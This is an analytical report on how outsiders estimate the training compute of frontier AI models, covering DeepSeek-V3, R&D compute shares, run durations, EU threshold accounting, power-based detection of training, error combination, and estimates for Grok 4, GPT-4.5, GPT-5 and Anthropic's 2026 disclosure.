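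Training took 2.788 million H800-hours. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations in that time, which implies 33% utilization. For the same run, utilization is 17% against the 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 22% against the lower 8-bit peak of 1,513 trillion that Denain and Wu use for the H800. An outsider who knew the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization of the higher 8-bit peak would estimate 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.4 times the actual figure. Assuming 40% of the 16-bit peak would give 4.0 × 10^24, only 21% too high.

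DeepSeek's engineers measured utilizations of 38.9% and 43.7% of the 16-bit peak, both higher than 33%. Part of the difference arises because the 33% figure counts all the hours, while the 14.8 trillion tokens belong to pre-training, which took 2.664 million of them. Dividing by the pre-training hours alone gives 35%.

Most of the remaining difference comes from which operations the engineers counted as useful. At their reported speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, the 38.9% figure implies 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula, which leaves out attention. The 43.7% figure implies 280 billion because it counts attention between every pair of tokens, including the half of the pairs that would link a token to later text, which the model isn't allowed to use. These two counts put pre-training at 3.7 or 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling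 Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10^24, using a separate formula. Even with good public data, estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 depending on which operations are counted as useful. All three are less than half the EU threshold.

DeepSeek may also have calculated its published chip-hours rather than logged them. It reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the published total of 2.664 million. If DeepSeek based this calculation on its normal training speed, the total excludes any time lost to breakdowns, and the company occupied its chips for somewhat longer than it reported.

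DeepSeek's famous cost of $5.6 million comes from the same hours. The company multiplied 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

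The figure excludes salaries, earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data, and the training of the R1-series model used to train V3 to reason. DeepSeek calculated it from an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, not from what it paid for its chips, so dividing it by any other price gives the wrong number of hours. At $1.50, for example, the result is 3.7 million hours, a third too many.

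## How much of a company's capacity goes into one training run

DeepSeek's published chip-hours are for a single model, but estimates based on data centers, chip purchases or cloud bills cover a whole company. To estimate the compute for one model, an analyst also needs to know what share of the company's chips were used to train it, and for how long. Companies rarely disclose either.

### Serving users or doing research

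AI companies use compute either to run finished models for customers or for research and development (R&D), which includes experiments, data generation and training. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users.

The $5 billion is partly Epoch AI's estimate. According to news reports on documents OpenAI shared with investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts 2024 research compute spending at $2 billion. Assuming three years would raise total R&D compute spending to $6 billion. Epoch AI combined training and research because it doesn't know how OpenAI distinguishes them. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections.

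Epoch AI has similar figures for three other companies:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which leaves $2.7 billion as the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI treats all of that as compute. If some of it paid for other things, the R&D share was higher than 60%.

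The split between R&D and serving users can change quickly. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An analyst who applied the 2024 R&D share to 2025 would have overestimated OpenAI's R&D compute by almost half.

Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute was the company's largest operating expense. The research firm Sacra notes that this expense covers more than serving customers. Outsiders who have only such a total still have to guess how much went into R&D.

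### Final runs at three companies

Only a small part of R&D compute goes into the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that part at three companies:

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Release dates of the models | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
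| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

A company pays for training months before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu compare each year's spending with the models released in the year that began one quarter later. They count both pre-training and later stages, and they count a base shared by several versions of a model only once.

The one-quarter delay is a rule of thumb, and a single large model can make the result sensitive to it. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of OpenAI's 9.6%. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the cluster that probably trained it, a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations:

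| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour. They imply 185 million chip-hours at a cost of $390 million, roughly four-fifths of what OpenAI spent on final runs. OpenAI released the model in early 2025, just before the end of the period the estimate covers. If it had released the model in April instead, the same method would have put the final-run share for 2024 at about 2%.

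The same inputs show why Epoch AI uses random draws to calculate its ranges. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high values gives $1.19 billion, nine times as much. But independent inputs are rarely all low or all high. If each one follows a log-normal distribution, in which overestimates and underestimates by the same factor are equally likely, 80% of random draws fall between about $205 million and $750 million, an error factor of 1.9.

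For most of the other models, Denain and Wu started with an estimate of training compute and converted it into chip-hours and then into dollars. For the two Chinese companies, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times, with 80% ranges of 15 to 35% for pre-training utilization and $1.50 to $3 for the price of a chip-hour. At the midpoints of those ranges, 10^24 FLOP of pre-training costs $2.6 million, and 80% of draws fall between $1.5 million and $4.5 million. In each draw they used the same pre-training utilization and price for every model, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. If chips cost $3 an hour, they cost that much for all of a company's models, so an error in the assumed price doesn't average out when the analyst adds the models together.

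The estimate for MiniMax is the least certain of the three. It depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because the $141 million in spending still includes research on Hailuo. The $141 million may also be wrong. It supposedly covers four quarters, but Epoch AI's table of company spending lists $142 million for only three of them. If the table is right, spending over the full year was higher and the final-run share was below 22.6%.

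Z.ai's share is probably a little too high as well, because its accounts list what it paid other companies for R&D compute but not the cost of R&D hardware it owned.

Denain and Wu considered whether a company's position in the industry could predict the share of its R&D compute that goes to final training runs. A developer behind the leaders can learn from their results, so it should need fewer experiments and use a larger share for final runs. MiniMax fits this theory but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

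### Shares of spending and shares of operations

If a company pays the same price for all its chips, a final training run's share of spending equals its share of chip-hours. Its share of operations is higher, because chips do less useful work per hour during experiments, which involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 40% utilization and the rest of its R&D achieved 20%, the final runs would account for 9.6% of R&D spending but 17.5% of R&D operations.

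Someone estimating the final runs' compute from a company's R&D chip-hours needs to take 9.6% of those hours and apply the final run's utilization only to them. Applying 40% utilization to all R&D chip-hours and then taking 17.5% of the result would overestimate that compute by a factor of 1.8.

The three estimates rule out the assumption that a company's whole capacity trains one model. OpenAI's total spending on compute in 2024, for example, was about 17 times the midpoint estimate of GPT-4.5's cost. The estimates are less useful for choosing a typical share. Consider a company with a million H100-equivalents, which supply 8.76 billion chip-hours in a year. If half of the chip-hours go to R&D and 9.6% of those go to final runs, the final runs get 420 million chip-hours, or 6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization in 16-bit format. Using OpenAI's 2024 split between R&D and serving and MiniMax's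 final-run share instead gives 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Both totals cover all the models the company released in a year, so the analyst still has to divide them among those models.

A company's past training runs don't reliably predict its next one either. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did. Scaling up GPT-4.5's compute in line with spending would have put GPT-5's at 1.8 times that amount.

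This evidence supports the case for audits. Outsiders can reasonably assume that a year's final training runs use roughly 10 to 25% of R&D compute, but they can't tell how much went into a particular model without information from the developer.

### How long a run lasts

The length of a training run is easier to bound. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training chip-hours work out to 54 days on 2,048 chips, and Llama 3.1 405B's published chip-hours work out to 78 days. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI found that training time has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 language models that were among the five largest when they came out.

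Epoch AI doesn't expect this growth to continue for long, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A developer that has to finish by a fixed date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and training methods. Suppose chips and methods together improve exponentially at a rate *g* per year, and the developer keeps using whatever it started with. A run of *L* years that ends on the deadline then achieves

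*effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)*

The first factor is the gain from training longer, and the second is the loss from starting with older technology. The product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that each year a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power as it did the year before. So *g* = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

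This simplified calculation reproduces Epoch AI's central estimate. The range around that estimate is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because the pace of improvement in methods is uncertain. If methods improve only twofold a year, the best length for a run is 12 months. On current trends, the longest runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

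The argument is weaker if a developer can upgrade during a run. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through with some engineering work, so it leaves growing budgets out of its main calculation. The limit is also purely economic, so a developer that wanted to stay below a cap on cluster size might accept a longer and less efficient run.

For an ordinary commercial developer, though, nine months is a useful upper limit on the length of a training run. If 100,000 H100s work on one model for 8.6 months at 40% utilization in 16-bit format, they perform 8.9 × 10^26 operations. In 100 days they perform 3.4 × 10^26. Someone who knows the size of the cluster but not the duration is therefore unlikely to misestimate the run's compute by more than a factor of about three. If runs stop getting longer, developers will have to use more chips at once to keep increasing training compute,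 so past shares of capacity may become a worse guide to future ones.

It is harder than it used to be to tell how much computing capacity one training run uses, because a large site can now hold many runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, or around 70 in the time GPT-4 took. Lee expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

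Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, can perform about 1.1 × 10^27 operations in a month at 40% utilization in 16-bit format. That is enough for one run above 10^27 FLOP, eleven at 10^26, or more than a hundred at 10^25. Satellite images and construction records would look the same in each case. Knowing who controls the site doesn't reveal the size of a run either, since companies move work around. According to Forlini, Anthropic has built software that assigns its workloads to different chips across several cloud providers.

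### What counts as training a model

Even someone with a complete log of a company's chip-hours would have to decide which ones belong to a given model. For the EU threshold, the main guidance on this is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

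As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule that would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Those inputs include the answers a model generates in reinforcement learning.

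| Compute used for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating answers in reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
| Generating reusable training data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Excluded |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Excluded |
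| Earlier training of reused or merged models | Counts | Counts, with a shared base counted once |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Need not count | Left open |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Excluded |

The Commission also exempts safety testing, the training of auxiliary models that score answers, and research that improves a model only through lessons its developers learn. The exemptions include recalculating intermediate results to save memory, which confirms that repeated operations don't count toward the threshold.

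The largest disagreement is over synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable data. They argue that the rules shouldn't treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that gets it from someone else.

Whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. By the usual formula, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose 3 trillion of those tokens are synthetic, selected from 30 trillion that a model of the same size generated. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, so generating all 30 trillion took another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 6 × 10^24 under Erben and colleagues' rule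 and 1.2 × 10^25 under the Commission's, which is above the threshold. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the Commission's total would also be 6 × 10^24, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

Counting chip-hours can instead underestimate a model's total training compute if the company started from an existing model. If a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 3 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The company's own chips did only the last 3 × 10^24, so even a perfect estimate from its hardware would miss most of the total. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and in this example it takes 38%.

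Epoch AI's final-run shares don't cover the same compute that the Commission would count toward a legal threshold. The shares leave out data generation, while the Commission would include the compute used to generate private synthetic data but leave out most of the experiments. The Commission's count for OpenAI in 2024 could therefore have been well above 9.6% of R&D spending, and outsiders can't tell by how much. Erben and colleagues add that developers other than DeepSeek have disclosed little about how they train models to reason, and that no current framework deals well with training that involves several interacting models.

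### Reading the split from a power meter

A detailed record of a site's power use might distinguish training from serving users. When many chips train one model together, they all calculate at high power, then draw around 30% less while they exchange results, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips that serve users don't share a cycle like this, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

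Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that searches a power record for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. They tested it on simulated five-minute records. One training run dominated the site's AI workload in half of the records, and serving users dominated it in the other half. All the records also included several small training jobs in the background. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the method detected at least 96% of the undisguised training runs. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Operators can lower the detection rate by disguising a run, but this can take extra compute.

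Nobody has tried the method on a real multi-chip site. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulated training on published measurements of data centers and chips, but they had to build their own model of serving users and haven't compared it with measured power. Real sites may also produce more false alarms, because some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of requests together, can have a cycle similar to that of training. The method also requires a trusted meter on the site's power supply, so it suits inspectors with legal access better than outside researchers.

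Continuous monitoring could show an inspector roughly when a training run started and stopped, and so how long it lasted, but not how many operations it used. The inspector would need to know the run's size to tell whether it was permitted, because a site may be allowed to train small models, which produce the same kind of signal. Total energy use offers only limited help. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone only weakly constrain the amount of computation.

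## How large the combined error is, and how estimates compare with disclosures

An outside estimate of training compute is the product of several uncertain numbers, but its total error is rarely as large as the product of their errors, because errors with separate causes partly cancel. The cost range for GPT-4.5 is an example.

### Combining independent errors

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the errors are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of their variances. Suppose each input has a log-normal distribution. On a logarithmic scale, its 90% range then extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the middle. Since that multiple is the same for every input, the ranges combine in the same way as the standard deviations. For links with error factors f₁, f₂ and so on, the combined error factor is

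*f = exp √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …]*

To combine the errors, one takes the logarithm of each factor, squares it, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and exponentiates the result. Two errors of a factor of 1.4 each combine to a factor of 1.6, whereas multiplying them would give 1.96.

The middle of a range is √(low × high), and its error factor is √(high ÷ low). For example, a utilization range of 30 to 50% has a middle of 39% and an error factor of 1.3.

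The table gives an example in which an outsider knows roughly how much computing capacity a company has and wants to estimate one model's training compute. The inputs are rounded, and the calculation treats them all as 90% ranges.

| Link | Assumed range | Error factor | Squared logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | – | 1.4 | 0.11 | 9% |
| Utilization | 30 to 50% | 1.3 | 0.07 | 6% |
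| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 1.4 | 0.11 | 9% |
| Duration | 80 to 160 days | 1.4 | 0.11 | 9% |
| Share of the company's chips | 5 to 30% | 2.4 | 0.80 | 66% |

The first four links combine to an error factor of 1.9, and adding the fifth raises it to 3.0. With a middle estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the true figure would have a 90% chance of lying between 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. Multiplying the five factors together would instead give 8.7.

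The error in the company's chip share dominates the combined error because squaring gives the largest error extra weight. A perfect survey of the company's data centers would remove all the error in capacity but reduce the combined error only from a factor of 3.0 to 2.9. If the company disclosed its chip share, the combined error would fall to a factor of 1.9.

The range for that share is a judgment, but GPT-4.5 falls within it. The midpoint estimate for its training run is 63,000 H100s, or 16% of the 384,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2024 according to Epoch AI's power model.

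Two of the other inputs are debatable, but changing them makes little difference. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for IT power is at 80% confidence. The equivalent at 90% is about 1.5, which would raise the total from 3.0 to 3.1. The number-format factor is probably too pessimistic, since training in 8-bit format is much less than twice as fast in practice. Epoch AI's study of R&D spending uses the 16-bit peak unless a developer specifically says it trained in 8-bit. With that convention and a utilization measured against the same peak, the first four links would combine to about 1.7.

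### Errors that don't cancel

The formula fails when one mistake affects several links. For example, an analyst who mistakes a site's H100s for GB200s can get both the number of chips and their speed wrong. If the analyst starts from the site's power, the two errors partly offset each other, and the estimate is about 1.8 times the true value. If the analyst starts from a correct chip count, only the speed is wrong, and the estimate is too high by the ratio of the chips' speeds, 2.53.

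Errors can also reinforce each other. An analyst who wrongly believes that a company has the newest chips may also assume that it trains in 8-bit format. If those two errors always occur together, their factors of 1.4 multiply to a combined error factor of 1.96.

Averaging over many models doesn't remove a shared error. Suppose an analyst estimates the training compute of 25 models, with an error factor of 3 for each estimate. If the errors are independent, the geometric average of the estimates has an error factor of only 1.25. But if the analyst used the same uncertain utilization for every model, and this contributes a factor of 1.4 to the error in each estimate, the average has an error factor of 1.5. Adding more models can't reduce it below 1.4. A graph of training compute over time can therefore be too high throughout even if it looks smooth.

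A correctly calculated range is still misleading if its central estimate is wrong. An outsider who assumes 39% utilization for a run that was mostly reinforcement learning at 10% will overestimate its compute by a factor of almost four, which is outside the factor-of-three range even if every other input is exactly right.

### Epoch AI's confidence classes

Epoch AI doesn't calculate a separate error factor for every model in its database. It assigns each one to a class according to the available evidence:

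| Class | 90% interval | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reports the compute or all the inputs, or everything except the utilization |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Another important input is ambiguous |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Credible ranges for unreported inputs, such as training time and hardware |

For example, the compute estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, falls in the middle category. Its developers said they trained it for a week on one V100, so the chip-hours are known. But they didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialized units for multiplying matrices, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

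The example above has an error factor of 3.0, which would just fit the "Confident" class. However, its evidence is closer to that of the "Speculative" class, since the developer reported neither the hardware nor the duration. One reason for the mismatch is that Epoch AI's label covers three values (training compute, parameters and the amount of training data) and describes the most uncertain of them. A model can therefore be "Speculative" because nobody knows its size, even if the compute estimate is fairly good. Another reason is that the wide intervals allow for a mistaken assumption, while the formula doesn't.

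Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 figure as an example of a speculative estimate, because it rests on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data that SemiAnalysis examined suggested that OpenAI trained the model on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so at full speed those chips would have performed 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies 33% utilization.

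If the leak is accurate, the estimate can't be far off. Utilization of 30 to 50% over 90 to 100 days gives 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas an error factor of 31 would allow 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates 2.5 × 10^25 for pre-training, 19% more than Epoch AI's figure. That agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two estimates use different evidence. Epoch AI also labels the GPT-4 estimate inconsistently. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, it labels the estimate "Low-precision" and reserves "Speculative" for others.

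For individual models, Epoch AI sometimes gives narrower ranges than these classes. Its study of OpenAI's spending used 80% ranges of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, 10^24 to 10^25 for the smaller GPT-4o mini, and 10^24 to 10^26 for Sora Turbo, a video generator. Those are error factors of 2.2, 3.2 and 10, so the quality of the evidence varies widely even among models from one company in one year.

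### Estimating compute from test scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing about hardware or data, the model's test scores can provide a rough estimate of its training compute. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score and takes the median across tests. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

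Epoch AI checked the method by withholding models with known compute one at a time and estimating each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and 90% of the errors were between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. The method estimated 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about a third below the true 3.8 × 10^25. For Qwen2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

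Estimating training compute from benchmark scores also tends to overstate the figure for newer models, because training methods improve and the curve is fitted to older models. Epoch AI declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also declined to use it for reasoning models such as o1, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. Both problems affect nearly every leading model of 2026.

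### Grok 4

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, should be among the leading models whose training compute is easiest to estimate. xAI trained it at Colossus, its own data center in Memphis, so outsiders didn't have to work out how a cloud company had divided its chips among customers. They also knew that the site held H100s, and xAI discussed its training runs publicly. If the number and type of chips are known and the whole cluster works on one model, only utilization, number format and duration remain uncertain. Using the factors from the illustrative case, these three give a combined error of a factor of 1.7.

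Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and calls it the largest known training run. A larger run would be missing from the record if the company had said nothing about it.

The Grok 4 estimate starts from Grok 3, the previous model, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and labels "High-precision". Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on details about Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI scaled it up. That equals 100,000 H100s running for 102 days.

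The energy estimate multiplies those chip-hours by four numbers:

- 700 watts, the maximum power of the H100
- 2.03, for the servers and network
- 1.2, the assumed PUE
- 0.75, because average power during training is about three-quarters of the peak

The product is 1.28 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, or about 310 gigawatt-hours for the whole run. An inspector with the electricity bill could reverse the calculation to find the chip-hours.

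Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways, and both gave a median of $490 million. The first method multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The second added the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of electricity at $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Electricity came to between $25 million and $62 million, so most of the cost was hardware.

The agreement between the two cost estimates is some evidence about prices, but it doesn't test the compute estimate, because both methods start from the same 246 million chip-hours. If the true number were twice as high, both costs would double, and so would Epoch AI's estimates of the run's water use (750 million liters) and carbon dioxide emissions (150,000 tons).

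The chip-hours and the operation count are not fully consistent. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million chip-hours would yield 8.8 × 10^26 operations, so a count of 5 × 10^26 implies 57% utilization, which is above the usual range for pre-training and far above the range for reinforcement learning. At 40% utilization, the same chip-hours would yield 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Training partly in 8-bit format could explain the difference, but so could an error in either figure.

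Epoch AI warns that its estimates for Grok 4 depend largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. For example, Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. An outsider can't convert this into a total without knowing how much compute Grok 3's reinforcement learning used. If it was 1% of Grok 3's compute, a tenfold increase would add 9% to the total, bringing it to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If it was 10%, the increase would add 90%, bringing the total to 8.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

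Other outside estimates differed by more than that, about tenfold, even though they concerned a single site with one owner that made frequent announcements. Transformer reports that some people thought xAI might have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10^26.

Colossus is no longer such an easy case, because Anthropic now rents the site and also uses several others. The number of chips in Memphis therefore no longer shows how large one company's training run could be.

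### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's figures for it conflict. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, without a derivation. The 185 million H100-hours estimated from the model's probable training cluster suggest four times as much, 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization in 16-bit format. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of 10^26 FLOP, and even the lowest values for the cluster, 40,000 chips for 90 days, give 1.2 × 10^26.

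Outside estimates for GPT-5 are around 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than either figure for GPT-4.5, but the reduction could be as small as a fifth or as large as four-fifths. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the decrease to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training, the stages that come after pre-training.

Extrapolating from earlier releases would have overestimated GPT-5's training compute. Transformer notes that each new GPT generation had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 FLOP, 20 times the outside estimate.

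Starting from OpenAI's computing capacity would have produced a smaller error in the same direction. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If those were all H100s, they could have performed 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. A single run using 12% of that, the middle of the illustrative range, would have used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. This is about four times the outside estimate for GPT-5, which exceeds the factor-of-three range.

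On those assumptions, 5 × 10^25 FLOP was only 3% of what the fleet could have done. The share of chip-hours was probably higher, because reinforcement learning gets fewer operations from each hour. According to You, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed them for users and experiments. OpenAI's other uses for the chips had grown along with its capacity.

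The 5 × 10^25 figure is also an outside estimate, so this comparison doesn't test the capacity calculation against a disclosure. If that figure is too low, the calculation may have been closer to the true value than it looks.

### Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models take to train. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss figures the same day, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan's article repeats the statement about compute.

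*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a fuller account of Kaplan's explanation. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have driven so much of recent progress that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's abilities than pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need enormous amounts of it.

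McCandlish put "most" of a group of models below 10^26 FLOP but didn't name them or give a total for any one. A company that releases several small models for each large one could truthfully say the same even if its largest models used far more. Because the statement mentions frontier models, the models below the limit can't all be minor releases, but some leading models may still have exceeded it.

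Anthropic's statement also covers only released models, so it does not include the compute used for three unreleased models that, according to 机器之心, appear in Kaplan's charts. Those models date from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

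It is also not entirely clear which operations Anthropic counted. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It presumably excludes experiments and may exclude the generation of synthetic data. If it does exclude synthetic data, a model's total under the European Commission's rules, which count the generation of private synthetic data, could be higher than the total Anthropic had in mind.

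Several outside figures are well above 10^26, and the disclosure doesn't refute most of them:

| Outside figure | FLOP | Conflict with the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | None, because Anthropic released the model in 2025 |
| Nesov, Claude Opus 4.x | 3 × 10^26 | Probably, for at least some versions |
| Guesses for the largest models of 2026 | About 10^27 | None, if those models are among the exceptions |
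| David Sacks, leading frontier models | About 10^27 | None, unless it describes most Claude models |

Epoch AI estimated Claude Opus 4's training compute indirectly, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Because Opus 4 was a larger and later model, Epoch AI put it between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It also suggested that Opus 4 might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, but this comparison is loose because its figures for those two models differ by a factor of seven. The recorded value for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, above the range's geometric midpoint of 10^26. The lower part of the range now seems more likely, since Anthropic trained some stronger models in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, although it may have become more efficient in the year between.

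Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave his figure four days before the disclosure, while arguing against a legal cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives no calculation for it. Other guesses of around 10^27 FLOP assume that about 200,000 H100s spent three months training one model in 8-bit format at 40% utilization. The total would be half as large in 16-bit format at the same utilization. It is still unknown whether any company did this in 2026, and You had expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

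The disclosure does count against estimates that rely only on a company's computing capacity. Epoch AI put Anthropic at 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In 100 days, at 40% utilization in 16-bit format, that fleet could perform 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP. If one run used 12% of the chips, it would use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a 90% range of 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that range, including at least some that advanced the frontier as well as the smallest ones, which nobody would expect to reach it.

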